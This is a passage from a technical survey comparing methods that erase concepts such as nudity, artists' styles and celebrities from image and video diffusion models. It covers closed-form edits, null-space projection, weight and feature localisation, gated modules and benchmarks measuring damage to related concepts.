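| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

Erasing the styles of up to about 100 artists changes the pictures the model makes from captions that don't ask for an artist's style, but the pictures still match their captions and look about as good as before. By 500 artists, the model is badly damaged.

The formula shows where this comes from. Write N for the matrix that UCE inverts. The edit moves the output for any embedding p, listed or not, by

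Σ_{i∈E} (v_i* − W_old c_i) (c_iᵀ N⁻¹ p)

Each target adds a shift in its own direction, scaled by how much p overlaps with that target. An everyday caption overlaps a little with every artist's name, if only because they are all ordinary English text. The common part of these shifts probably adds up, because the names resemble each other and are all mapped to the same kind of anchor, whereas shifts in random directions would partly cancel out.

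The size of the embedding space, which has 768 dimensions, also limits how many targets an edit can change while staying narrow. If each target took up its own direction, unrelated to the others, one target would affect about 0.1% of a random embedding's squared length, 100 would affect 13%, and 500 would affect 65%. Real artists' names overlap, so they take up fewer directions, but an edit that rewrites hundreds of the 768 can't be narrow.

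Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. However, they retained whichever artists they didn't remove, so the retain set shrank from 999 names to 500 and finally to none as removals increased. Part of the collapse may therefore come from losing the retain set's protection, and their test can't separate the two explanations.

The limit of about 100 also depends on the targets, since UCE broke down after far fewer removals with celebrities than with artists. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used UCE to remove celebrities, then measured how often a face classifier recognised 100 others who had not been removed. The rate fell from 89.7% in the original model to 71.2% after ten removals, 31.9% after 50 and 20.9% after 100. By 50 removals, the CLIP score on everyday captions had fallen from 26.5 to 13.5.

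### RECE and MACE

Several later methods keep UCE's basic calculation but change other parts of the method. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced RECE, which repeats the edit because some embeddings can still make the model produce the target concept after the first round. RECE finds these embeddings with a second closed-form calculation and removes them too, with an extra term that limits the effect on unrelated concepts. The whole process takes about three seconds.

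Each round adds to the target list, so RECE should remove more than UCE but also disturb other concepts more. Li and colleagues' tests on Snoopy fit this. The CLIP score for Snoopy prompts fell from 28.5 in the original model to 23.2 after UCE and 18.4 after RECE. Pictures of four other cartoon characters also differed more from the original model's after RECE, with an average FID of 28.8, compared with 25.4 after UCE. That trade-off looks good for a developer who needs thorough removal, though Li and colleagues argue that Snoopy was already gone at 23.2 and that pushing the score lower is over-erasure.

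*MACE* (2024) removes many concepts at once by combining closed-form edits with training. It first adjusts the key and value matrices with a formula that, like UCE's, uses the embeddings of the targets, their replacements and the retained concepts. It then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each target. According to *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), this training weakens the target's activation in the regions of the attention maps where the target appears. A final closed-form step merges the LoRAs into one set of weights while keeping them from interfering with each other.

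Giving each target its own adapter helps a great deal with long lists. After MACE removed 100 celebrities, the classifier recognised them in 4.8% of pictures. It recognised the celebrities MACE had not removed in 80.2%, compared with 20.9% under UCE. MACE takes about 29 minutes, while UCE takes two seconds. MACE can also disturb other concepts more than UCE does. In the Snoopy test, pictures of the other characters had an average FID of 87.5 under MACE, more than three times the figure for UCE.

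### Editing only in unused directions

UCE's retain term is a soft constraint that penalizes shifts in retained concepts but doesn't forbid them. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* proves that when UCE removes a single target, any retained concept that overlaps with the target must shift by at least a fixed fraction of the target's shift, where the measure of overlap takes account of the whole list. In the example above, the tiger moved 17% as far as the cat.

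The alternative is to forbid the shift. Stack the retained embeddings as the columns of a matrix C_P. If the change ΔW satisfies

ΔW C_P = 0

then every retained concept gets exactly the same output as before. To find such changes, compute the eigenvectors of C_P C_Pᵀ and pick out those with an eigenvalue of zero. They are the directions that no retained concept uses, and together they make up what mathematicians call the null space. Let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto these directions. Double projections then takes r = P c, the part of the target's embedding that lies in unused directions, and makes the change

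ΔW = W_old (c* − c) rᵀ / ‖r‖²

where c* is the embedding of the replacement. The target now gets the replacement's old output exactly, and the retained concepts don't move.

The method is named after a further, optional projection that chooses the replacement, c*. The developer lists one or more safe concepts, and c* is the mixture of their embeddings closest to the target. With a richer set of safe concepts, the target usually moves a shorter distance.

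In the two-dimensional example, retaining the tiger leaves one unused direction, (0.6, −0.8). The exact edit removes the cat completely and does not shift the tiger, so it scores perfectly on the two measures most papers would report, removal and preservation of listed concepts. But it shifts the rabbit by 1.6, up from 1.15 with the soft constraint, and even the lion's shift rises from 0.19 to 0.47.

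Part of this carries over to 768 dimensions. The size of the change is ‖W_old (c* − c)‖ / ‖r‖, so it grows as r shrinks, and r shrinks when the retained concepts resemble the target. In the example, r has length 0.6. If the cosine similarity between the tiger and the cat were 0.95 instead of 0.8, r would have length 0.31 and the change to the matrix would be nearly twice as large. Exactly protecting the target's nearest neighbours therefore requires the largest changes in the remaining directions. Experiments are needed to determine whether anything valuable lies in those directions.

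#### When the retain set fills the space

SPEED starts from the problem with trying to retain every concept. The number of unused directions is 768 minus the number of independent directions in the retain set, so a large and varied set leaves none. Earlier null-space methods, which came from editing language models, worked around this limit by also treating directions with small but nonzero eigenvalues as unused. The retained concepts do use those directions a little, so the edit still shifts these concepts.

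Li and colleagues' SPEED retains fewer concepts and chooses them better. It first computes the edit with no protection and measures how far each candidate for the retain set would move. It keeps only the candidates that would move more than average, then adds copies of them, altered slightly in the directions to which the matrix responds least so that their meaning stays nearly the same. Finally, it requires the edit to preserve exactly the embeddings of the start-of-prompt marker and the empty prompt used for guidance, because both affect every image.

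SPEED tests these steps by removing Van Gogh's style and measuring, again by FID, how far pictures in four other artists' styles moved from the original model's. With plain null-space projection the average was 50.4. Protecting the two special embeddings lowered it to 48.2, choosing the retained concepts to 38.0, and adding the altered copies to 29.4. UCE, which uses ordinary least squares, averaged 44.5 for the same four artists. Plain projection therefore did more damage than least squares, although it also removed slightly more of Van Gogh's style, and nearly all of SPEED's advantage came from deciding what to protect.

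With that selection, the method scales well. After removing 100 celebrities, the model still drew recognisable pictures of them 5.9% of the time, slightly more than with MACE, but it drew recognisable pictures of the other celebrities 85.5% of the time, compared with 80.2% for MACE. Li and colleagues report an editing time of five seconds. *HOSE* adds about three hours of preparation to SPEED's time, though a developer can reuse that preparation for later targets.

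*ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also projects the change onto unused directions. But cross-attention mixes the outputs of all the words in the prompt, which can bring back a trace of the target even if the edited matrices give retained concepts the right keys and values. ACE therefore also changes the keys and values it assigns to the target. It keeps only the part of the intended new key that lies outside the directions of the retained concepts' values, and only the part of the new value that lies outside the directions of their keys.

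ACE damages the model much less than UCE does when removing a very large number of concepts. After 1,000 removals, its CLIP score on everyday captions was 29.2 and its FID 47.4, compared with 22.1 and 69.2 for UCE. Both left nudity in 2% of the I2P pictures, down from 14%. Wang and colleagues describe ACE's pictures after 1,000 removals as indistinguishable from the original model's, which is hard to reconcile with an FID more than three times the original 14.4. Their object test also shows heavy losses. After they removed 1,000 objects, a classifier recognised related objects, such as a truck after the removal of "driver", in 53.0% of ACE's pictures, compared with 3.5% for UCE and 88.2% for the original model.

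### The two newest methods

The paper on double projections, from the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, tests the exact version of the idea on short lists of object classes and artists, removing one at a time. The figures below for retained concepts are drops, in percentage points, in how often a classifier or CLIP recognised the other classes or artists.

| Test | Target recognised before | After UCE | After double projections | Others' drop, UCE | Others' drop, double projections |
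| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Five artists, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.5% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Ten objects, FLUX | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Double projections did better on both counts in every row, and took about as long as UCE, roughly seven seconds. (One sentence in the paper gives UCE's drop on FLUX as 23.9%, but that is its figure for the targets.)

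Two of the ten classes, golf balls and cassette players, account for most of the gap in removal on Stable Diffusion. UCE left golf balls recognisable in 56% of pictures and cassette players in 12%, while on the other eight classes the two methods were nearly equal, at 1.3% and 0.8%. The failure is probably because UCE edits only the last token of a name, so an edit for "golf ball" acts on "ball" but not "golf". Gandikota and colleagues had reported 0.8% for golf balls with UCE, so the choice of replacement must matter as well, and a developer could fix the problem without any projection.

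The smaller drops in the other classes are better evidence for the method, but it guarantees exact preservation, so there should have been no drop at all. The paper attributes the drop to the text encoder, which adds information about a word's position and the words around it in a real prompt, while the constraint protects only the embedding of the concept's name. "Church" in "a photo of a church at night" therefore has a somewhat different embedding from the protected one, and the edit can change it. On FLUX, the researchers edited the encoder's first layer instead, where each word still has a fixed embedding, and the drop was smaller.

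This is a serious caveat for nudity, because the concepts a developer wants to keep appear in widely varied prompts. These tests also measured preservation mostly on the classes that the edit was built to protect. They show that listed concepts are preserved well, but they are much weaker evidence about unlisted concepts such as the rabbit.

HOSE targets nudity and violence together and uses a sample of everyday COCO captions as its retain set. Its tests use other COCO captions, so they cover unlisted content, but only of the same everyday kind. Its projection works like the others, except that it divides each layer's eigenvalues by the largest one and treats directions whose result falls below a threshold as free to edit. The threshold is 0.05 in the shallow layers and 0.2 in most of the deep ones, so the deep layers can change more. At 0.2, an edit can use directions in which the retained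 captions have up to a fifth as much weight as in their main direction, not only those in which they have none.

*HOSE* also reports results with the same threshold in every layer, which makes it possible to see what the threshold does:

| Edit | NudeNet detections on I2P | FID | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 560 | 32.57 | 26.38 |
| UCE | 159 | 38.60 | 23.98 |
| RECE | 98 | 40.37 | 24.85 |
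| SPEED | 109 | 37.82 | 25.98 |
| HOSE, 0.05 everywhere | 178 | 31.26 | 26.20 |
| HOSE, thresholds by layer | 116 | 34.87 | 26.12 |
| HOSE, 0.2 everywhere | 54 | 40.28 | 25.25 |

Projection does seem to help here. HOSE with the loose threshold has about the same FID as RECE with roughly half the detections, and the layered version, which varies the threshold by depth, has a better FID than SPEED with nearly the same number. But HOSE still has a trade-off, since loosening the threshold cuts detections from 178 to 54 and raises FID by nine points. The layered version's 116 detections are exactly halfway between those two settings, and its FID is only about a point better than halfway. Varying the threshold by depth therefore helps a little, but most of the result comes from picking a middle setting.

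The removal figures are also sensitive to NudeNet's confidence threshold. At 0.7, the paper's usual setting, NudeNet made 116 detections after HOSE and 159 after UCE. At 0.5 the counts are 391 and 395, and at 0.8 both are 45. Some counts for individual body parts even rise as the threshold goes up, which can't happen if the images are the same. Although HOSE has a lower total than UCE at 0.7, it did worse on the most important category, exposed female breasts, with 56 detections compared with 38 for UCE and 30 for SPEED. Classifiers also flagged a larger share of images as harmful for HOSE (2.14%) than for UCE (1.82%), compared with 3.86% for the original model. The main argument for HOSE is its better image quality, but it didn't have that advantage over SPEED when the target was Van Gogh's style. Pictures in other styles changed by an LPIPS distance of 0.39 with HOSE and 0.25 with SPEED.

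These results suggest that projection improves the trade-off, but the developer still has to choose the retain set and the threshold. A short retain set protects the concepts it lists, but the edit can damage any others. A long one requires a threshold, which plays the same role as λ in TIME. *HOSE* therefore recommends stronger settings for public image generators and milder ones where image quality matters more.

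## Confining the edit to a few neurons, features or image regions

Closed-form methods limit the directions in which an edit can change the model, but every prompt still passes through the edited matrices. Other methods change only the weights that contribute most to the target, the internal features that respond to it, or the parts of a picture where it appears. They all assume that the target is in a specific part of the network or picture, and that little else depends on that part.

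### Switching off the responsible weights

CAD (Component Attribution for Diffusion Models) scores every weight by how much it contributes to the target. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, start by measuring how much difference the target's name makes to the predicted noise:

J = ‖ε_θ(z_t, c_b) − ε_θ(z_t, c)‖²

Here c is the target and c_b is a neutral prompt, such as an empty one. If zeroing a weight makes J much smaller, that weight matters to the target. Trying this separately for hundreds of millions of weights would take far too long, so CAD estimates the effect from the slope of J:

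a_i = w_i ∂J/∂w_i

For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 gets a score of 0.1, so zeroing it should lower J by about 0.1. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all the weights. CAD then zeroes the highest-scoring weights, up to a limit in each row of a matrix. The edit takes about a minute.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing 0.075% of the weights cut NudeNet's detections on I2P from 798 to 43, and the CLIP score on everyday captions barely changed. Nguyen and colleagues zeroed at most 0.03% of the weights in two newer models. Detections fell by 87% on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger U-Net model, and by 69% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The 69% overstates the result, because much of the drop came from armpits, bellies and feet. Detections of buttocks, female breasts and genitals fell by about half on Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 169 to 83, compared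 with 88% on SDXL. CAD also did more damage on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the CLIP score fell from 32.08 to 30.63.

Even on the older model, changing very few weights can damage other content. When CAD removed ten object classes one at a time, a classifier recognised the target in only 1.8% of pictures on average, but the classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 71.2%. In the same test, UCE kept accuracy on the other classes at about 79%, although it rewrites far more weights. This is probably because zeroing a weight removes everything it did for every prompt, while UCE adjusts the matrices mainly along the target's direction.

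The type of layer mattered greatly. The figures above come from feed-forward layers, which process each location in the latent separately. When Nguyen and colleagues zeroed weights in cross-attention instead, accuracy on the other classes dropped to 42.3%, and the target still appeared in 25.4% of pictures. UCE and ESD-x both edit cross-attention, so the best place for an edit depends on the kind of edit.

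### Retraining a single block

SurgUn and HiRM, both from 2026, each retrain only one whole block of the network. Ranjan, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduce SurgUn in *Forgetting is Competition*. To find the block, they trained each of several candidates separately, generated pictures, and picked the one that best combined removal with preservation. On SDXL this was the middle block for objects and a later one for styles.

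SurgUn trains the chosen block to associate the target's prompt with unrelated things. Its objective is to make this small:

log E‖ε_θ(z_t, p) − ε_d‖² − log E‖ε_θ(z_t, p) − ε_u‖²

where p is the target's prompt, such as "bird", ε_d is the noise that would lead to a picture of something else, such as a candle, and ε_u is the noise that would lead to a bird. E is an average over training examples. The substitutes come from a fixed list of 100 varied concepts. When the researchers tried other ways of choosing substitutes, including the concepts nearest to the target or furthest from it, the balance between removal and preservation was worse.

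*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* introduces HiRM, which edits the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. Earlier research had traced visual attributes to the encoder's first block, but training that block to give random outputs for nudity badly damaged everyday pictures, lowering the CLIP score from 0.310 to 0.187. The paper's proposed explanation is that early blocks hold basic pieces of meaning that many concepts use, and later blocks assemble them. HiRM therefore changes only the first block's weights, but trains them so that the last block's output for the target concept points in a random direction or towards a safer concept. With the safer-concept version, the share of I2P pictures with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.66%, while the CLIP score fell only from 0.315 to 0.306.

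Both papers report results on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of object classes and painting styles:

| | SurgUn (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | HiRM (safer-concept version) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it retrains | One attention block in the U-Net | The first block of the text encoder |
| Objects: target removed | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Objects: other objects kept | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| Styles: target removed | 97.8% | 96.2% |
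| Styles: other styles kept | 90.3% | 92.7% |

The two methods edit different networks and get similar results, which is some evidence against the idea that each concept is stored in one place. A model processes a concept in many stages between prompt and image, and a developer can apparently suppress it at several of them.

### Isolating features

Individual weights and neurons often take part in several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that splits a layer's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. It learns a large dictionary of directions w_i, called features, and describes each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

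h ≈ Σ_i z_i w_i

The number z_i measures how strongly feature i is active, and most of these values are zero. Ideally, one feature responds to nudity, another to skin and another to beaches, so a developer could turn down the nudity feature without changing the others.

In practice, harmful and harmless features overlap. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove only the part of nudity that doesn't overlap with harmless features. It picks the features that are much more active on nude prompts than on harmless ones, subtracts them, and runs the result through the autoencoder again. It then protects the harmless features whose activity changes most, because those are the ones the subtraction would damage.

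Let d be the combined contribution of the nudity features and P the matrix that projects onto the protected features' directions. *OrthoEraser* changes the activation to

h′ = h − λ (I − P) d

This is the same kind of projection as in the closed-form methods, but it acts on activations while the model runs, and the method finds the protected directions itself. Suppose d is (0.8, 0.6) and a protected "skin" feature lies along (1, 0). Subtracting all of d would take 0.8 away from skin. The projection leaves only (0, 0.6) to subtract, so skin doesn't change, but the part of nudity that lies along the skin direction also stays. If d were (0.95, 0.3), only (0, 0.3) would be left to subtract, and a developer would have to raise λ to have much effect. The researchers chose λ = 3 because lower values left harmful content and higher ones changed the rest of the picture.

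On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method cut NudeNet's detections from 646 to 5 and left the CLIP score almost unchanged (31.33, against 31.34). The paper also reports an FID of 1.15, against 16.64 for suppressing the nudity features directly, but this comparison is doubtful. All three results given for direct suppression match those of SNCE, an earlier method in the same paper. An FID of 1.15 can only come from comparing the edited model's pictures with the original model's, while 16.64 is typical of a comparison with real photographs. The drop in detections and the CLIP score are better evidence that the projection helps.

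#### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what a layer does to its input, so it can take that layer's place. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, use one in a method called BLOCK. They noticed that Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity all have a narrow layer that carries information from the text encoder to the network that draws the picture. They replace it with

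z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc), y = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the encoded text and y is the output that the old layer would have given. TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training needs only prompts and the old layer's outputs, so nobody has to run the full image model. It takes about an hour and a half for each of the two diffusion models.

Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which determines what the feature adds to the output. To remove a target, BLOCK finds the features that activate on the words in the target's name and rewrites their columns so that those words give the same output as an empty token. This takes about a second. Unlike *OrthoEraser*, BLOCK doesn't look for harmless features to protect, so it depends on the transcoder having already separated them from the target.

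On FLUX, BLOCK cut nudity detections from 605 to 153, while FID rose from 21.32 to 22.78. UCE left 173 detections, with a much worse FID of 30.71. BLOCK's score of 88.6% for removing styles from FLUX overstates its effect, because the classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of the unedited model's images. Leaving the model unedited would therefore have scored about 68%. UCE scored 67.4%, so it had no measurable effect.

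BLOCK also did worse on styles that the transcoder hadn't seen in training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it removed 52.6% of unseen styles, compared with 71.2% of seen ones. A developer who discovers a new problem after release may therefore have to retrain the transcoder.

Kumar, Joly and colleagues stress that users can't detach the transcoder, because the model needs it to run. This is an advantage over add-on modules, but mainly for models whose original weights were never public. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are already public.

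### Acting only where the target appears

SPM (2024), Receler (2024) and GLoCE (2025) add small modules and leave most of the model unchanged. SPM chooses which modules to use by comparing the prompt with each target's name. Receler trains lightweight "erasers" to work mainly in the image regions where the target appears. GLoCE adds a gate to its module so that the correction applies only to image features that look like the target.

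In outline, a gated module changes a feature h at one location in the picture to

h′ = h + g(h) · m(h)

where m(h) is the correction and g(h) is close to 1 if the target seems to be there and close to 0 otherwise. If the gate worked perfectly, a street behind a removed celebrity would come out exactly as before.

Confining the correction this way works well when the content to keep is in a different part of the picture. Shi and colleagues, who developed the neighbour-aware method NLCE, tested prompts that asked for a removed celebrity together with one who was meant to be kept. With GLoCE, a classifier recognised the removed person in at most 1.3% of pictures and the other person in about 95%. With UCE, which has no gate, it recognised the other person in only 57–59%.

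The gate is much less useful for protecting concepts that resemble the erased one, because it determines where to erase but not which features to keep there. Suppose a developer removes one dog breed, the bluetick coonhound, and a user asks for a beagle. The beagle has similar ears, coat and outline, so the gate may open over the whole dog. The module would then change the beagle and preserve only the background.

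The results on dogs fit this explanation. After GLoCE targeted the bluetick, the classifier still recognised it in 28% of pictures, and recognition of other breeds fell to 73.6%. After it targeted the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the classifier still recognised that breed in 84% of pictures, and recognition of other breeds fell to about 74%. The gate was therefore too weak on the target breed and still affected the others. SPM removed both targets more fully but harmed other breeds more.

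NLCE deals with neighbours before it looks at the picture. It finds the directions of the target's embeddings, with projection P_F, and those of its neighbours, with projection P_N, and applies this matrix to the cross-attention keys and values:

P_c = (I − βP_F) + γP_N P_F

The first part removes a fraction β of the component along the target's directions. The second part adds back a fraction γ of what that component has in common with the neighbours. For a bluetick, this should restore what makes it a dog, but not what is specific to the breed.

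NLCE then runs the U-Net once to find the locations that still attend to the target's words. It runs the U-Net again with that attention reduced, and sets the features to zero wherever the remaining signal is above a threshold. The bluetick disappeared completely, and other breeds stayed recognisable in 75.9% of pictures. For the retriever, the figures were 16% and 79.1%. The final zeroing step rarely activated on the dogs. The only part of NLCE designed to protect neighbours is the matrix P_c, which does not depend on location in the picture.

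### FLUX, video and autoregressive models

These methods have transferred only partly to newer models. HiRM edits the CLIP text encoder, which FLUX also uses, so the edited encoder could be put into FLUX without further training. The CLIP score stayed at 0.308, but the share of I2P pictures with nudity fell only from 4.49% to 3.23%. One likely reason for the weak effect is that FLUX also encodes the prompt with T5, which HiRM does not edit. *OrthoEraser* reports 213 fewer nudity detections on FLUX, with almost no change in CLIP score. SurgUn transferred fairly well to SANA, a transformer-based image model, where it removed 93.5% of target objects and kept 91.2% of the others.

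#### Video

Xie, Liu and Zhang (*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, 2026) tested a confined edit on Wan2.2, an open-weight video model. Their method, CLEAR, puts a sparse autoencoder into one block of the text encoder and learns which block to use. To choose the block, it compares matched prompts with and without the target concept and favours the block where the target's features stand out most from those that both prompts activate. While the model runs, CLEAR subtracts the target's features at that block with strength γ.

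CLEAR left nudity in 11.1% of frames, compared with 67.3% for the original model and 18.6% for T2VUnlearning, a method that retrains the model. But its videos also matched their prompts less well:

| Wan2.2 | Frames with nudity | Match between video and prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 67.3% | 0.231 |
| T2VUnlearning | 18.6% | 0.217 |
| Simple subtraction, no autoencoder | 24.5% | 0.199 |
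| CLEAR, γ = 8 | 28.4% | 0.194 |
| CLEAR, γ = 10 | 11.1% | 0.175 |
| CLEAR, γ = 12 | 3.2% | 0.093 |

Some loss is unavoidable, since a video without nudity can't fully match a prompt that asks for it. But T2VUnlearning removed most of the nudity with a much smaller loss. At γ = 8, CLEAR did worse than T2VUnlearning on both measures, and slightly worse than simply subtracting the average difference between the matched prompts, so the autoencoder's advantage on Wan2.2 isn't clear from these numbers.

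CLEAR's frames kept their visual quality but showed less of what the user had asked for. CLEAR compared better on CogVideoX-2B, a smaller video model, where it left nudity in 14.6% of frames, against 19.6% for T2VUnlearning. Its frames there matched the prompt about as well as T2VUnlearning's and had clearly better image quality.

#### Autoregressive image models

Infinity predicts a single token for the whole picture, then a 2×2 grid, and so on up to full resolution, instead of removing noise from a latent. At the coarse scales, one token may have to represent both a person's body and the beach behind it, so there is no separate region to edit.

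*ScaleErasure* narrows its intervention in several ways. It skips the first two scales, which fix the overall layout, and the last ones, which only add detail. At the scales between, it selects the tokens whose attention scores suggest nudity, and then only some of the binary values that make up each token. For those values it replaces ordinary guidance with

ℓ = ℓ_uc + β(ℓ_safe − ℓ_unsafe)

where each ℓ is the model's raw score for a value, given an empty prompt (ℓ_uc), a safe concept or the unsafe one. This cut NudeNet's detections from 1,042 to 182, and added 9% to the time per picture.

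Selecting the tokens was essential. Without it, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 10.0% to 3.7%, but FID rose from 2.91 to 73.11, which means ordinary pictures were badly degraded. Selecting values within each token made little difference, since omitting that step raised FID only to 3.08. Confining the edit by region therefore works in this design too, provided the method starts only once the grid is fine enough. Like other sampling methods, the method leaves the weights unchanged.

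### Does nudity have a location of its own?

Nguyen and colleagues interpret CAD's results as confirming that knowledge is localised. They hypothesised that removing a few weights would stop the model from drawing a concept without affecting others. The results supported the first part well but did not fully support the second. Accuracy on other objects fell by 7 points on average, and by nearly 14 when the target was "garbage truck". Removing Rembrandt's style could also affect Caravaggio's. The researchers acknowledge that some weights serve several concepts.

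Successfully removing a concept by editing one part of a model is also weak evidence that the concept is stored there, because an edit can block a concept without changing where it is stored. When Ranjan and colleagues trained one block at a time, most blocks could suppress the target, but only a minority did so while consistently preserving other content. They tested three objects and three styles, so the result isn't direct evidence about nudity.

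Xie and colleagues ran a similar test on nudity in Wan2.2, editing every second block of the text encoder, one at a time. Editing any of the tested blocks from 2 to 16 reduced nudity to between 1.5% and 11.2% of frames, but also lowered the prompt-match score from 0.231 to 0.110 or less. Edits to blocks 18 to 22 kept the score between 0.165 and 0.193 but left nudity in 13% to 33% of frames. A gentler edit to an early block might have balanced the two better, and the paper gives two different nudity rates for block 18 (32.9% in this test and 10.9% elsewhere), so the individual numbers should be treated with caution. Still, the overall pattern suggests that nudity shares much of its representation with the rest of the scene.

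The HiRM paper argues that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object because it emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and how much skin is visible. These cues also appear in harmless pictures of swimmers, dancers and patients. Masks don't separate nudity from the person either, because both occupy the same part of the picture. Shi and colleagues concede that NLCE may leave some nudity at balanced settings, and that stronger settings reduce image quality.

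*ScaleErasure* reports that a simple linear classifier could distinguish safe from unsafe images very well using the model's predictions at early, coarse scales, and less well using later ones. But harmful and harmless content also share tokens at those early scales. A model can therefore contain a clear signal that an image will include nudity without having a separate part that someone could remove.

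CAD and *OrthoEraser* provide the best evidence that nudity can be separated from other content. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, both removed almost all nudity while leaving CLIP scores nearly unchanged. Those scores were measured on COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes, so they would hardly reflect damage to images of swimwear or anatomical drawings.

For now, confining the edit is most convincing for a target such as a celebrity, who has a distinctive face and occupies a separate part of the picture. For nudity, developers should assume that the model also uses some of the same features to draw ordinary bodies, and test those images before trusting that a small edit leaves them intact.

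## Measuring damage to related concepts and to image structure

To check whether an edit has spared swimmers and anatomical drawings, a developer has to generate them with the edited model. *Beyond Text Prompts* shows how much damage the usual scores can miss. It compares TICoE and Co-Erasing, two methods that use both reference pictures and words to learn what to remove. After removing "gun", both had a CLIP score of 0.304 on COCO captions. But on a test of related objects, cameras scored 92.1% after TICoE and 39.7% after Co-Erasing, compared with 92.5% for the original model. Phones and umbrellas fell to between 53% and 56% after Co-Erasing. None of these words is close in meaning to "gun", so the damage probably comes from the objects' shapes or the way people hold them. The same researchers designed TICoE and the test, so this is weak evidence that TICoE is the better method.

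FID also failed to reveal the damage in a larger test. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) removed each of 79 everyday objects in turn, then prompted the edited model for 15 other objects chosen at random and the five that ChatGPT considered most similar to the target. After ESD, FID improved from 42.9 to 34.8, but recognition fell from 94.4% to 87.8% for the random objects and from 94.5% to 74.6% for the similar ones. With UCE, recognition fell by 1 point for the random objects and 8.5 points for the similar ones. A developer who checked only random objects would therefore underestimate the damage to similar ones, which was about three times as large with ESD and more than eight times as large with UCE.

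Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the seven kinds of unsafe content in I2P. Scores for random objects stayed above 92% with ESD, UCE and MACE. Scores for harmless concepts that look like the unsafe ones fell from 63.1% to 48.0% with ESD, 57.0% with MACE and 61.9% with UCE. This is about as close as published benchmarks come to measuring how removing nudity affects ordinary bodies, though it averages nudity with categories such as hate and self-harm.

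The researchers also compared pictures of "a person" with pictures of "a man" and "a woman". After ESD, the neutral pictures leaned further towards the male ones in all five domains tested, and the bias score rose from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014. The paper also says that ESD consistently increased ethnic bias, but its own CLIP-based scores don't support this, since the score for Black people fell in every domain.

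### EraseBench

EraseBench, from a team led by Google researchers, sorts related concepts by how they relate to the target. *Erasing More Than Intended?* describes four relations:

- **Visual similarity.** The target is an animal such as "cat", and the concepts to keep look like it, such as tigers, lynxes and panthers.
- **Artistic style.** The target is an artist, and the concepts to keep are artists with similar styles. For Van Gogh these are Cézanne and Émile Bernard.
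- **Subset and superset.** The name is misleading, because most of the concepts to keep are siblings of the target. For "goldfish" they are guppies and clownfish, and for "latte" espresso and cappuccino.
- **Paired concepts.** People usually name the two together, as with sun and moon, lock and key, or cup and saucer.

The team gathered over 100 concepts from language models, ImageNet's categories and a catalogue of artists, and dropped any that the unedited model drew poorly. A language model wrote at least ten prompts for each concept, ranging from "an image of a tiger" to a tiger on a rocky outcrop under a blue sky. The team generated ten pictures per prompt from Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after editing it with each of five methods, ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the model against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

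CLIP then classified each picture, and the table gives the share in which it recognised the requested concept. The first three columns come from the visual-similarity test. The last two come from the tests on artists and pairs, and cover only the concepts to keep.

| Method | Target | Its synonyms and subtypes | Similar objects to keep | Similar artists to keep | Other half of a pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
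| Original model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE preserves neighbours best in every column, but on objects it leaves the target recognisable in two pictures out of five. The other four methods all keep similar objects at about 65%, so Receler does no more damage to them than ESD does, even though it leaves only a third as much of the target. Receler does much more damage than ESD to similar artists, keeping 22.8% compared with 40.3%.

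The team also combines removal and preservation into one number, the harmonic mean of three scores. Two of the scores measure removal (of the target and of its synonyms), and only one measures preservation. Receler therefore ranks first on objects with 77.6, and UCE last with 49.3. A developer who cares more about preservation would rank them differently, so the separate scores are more useful than the combined one.

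The damage is also uneven, which an average doesn't show. After Receler removed "cat", CLIP recognised tigers in 27% of pictures, panthers in 15% and lynxes in 12%, compared with 84% or more for each in the original model. Houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100% with all five methods, so a developer who tested only unrelated concepts could miss the damage. Two concepts are too few to show that everything unrelated is safe, though, and ESD's broader version damaged unrelated objects badly in earlier tests.

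Other benchmarks give broadly similar results on which methods spare related content. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) measures how precisely a method confines its effect to the target. For celebrity targets, the original model averaged 0.698, UCE 0.696, MACE 0.469, ESD 0.384 and Receler 0.337.

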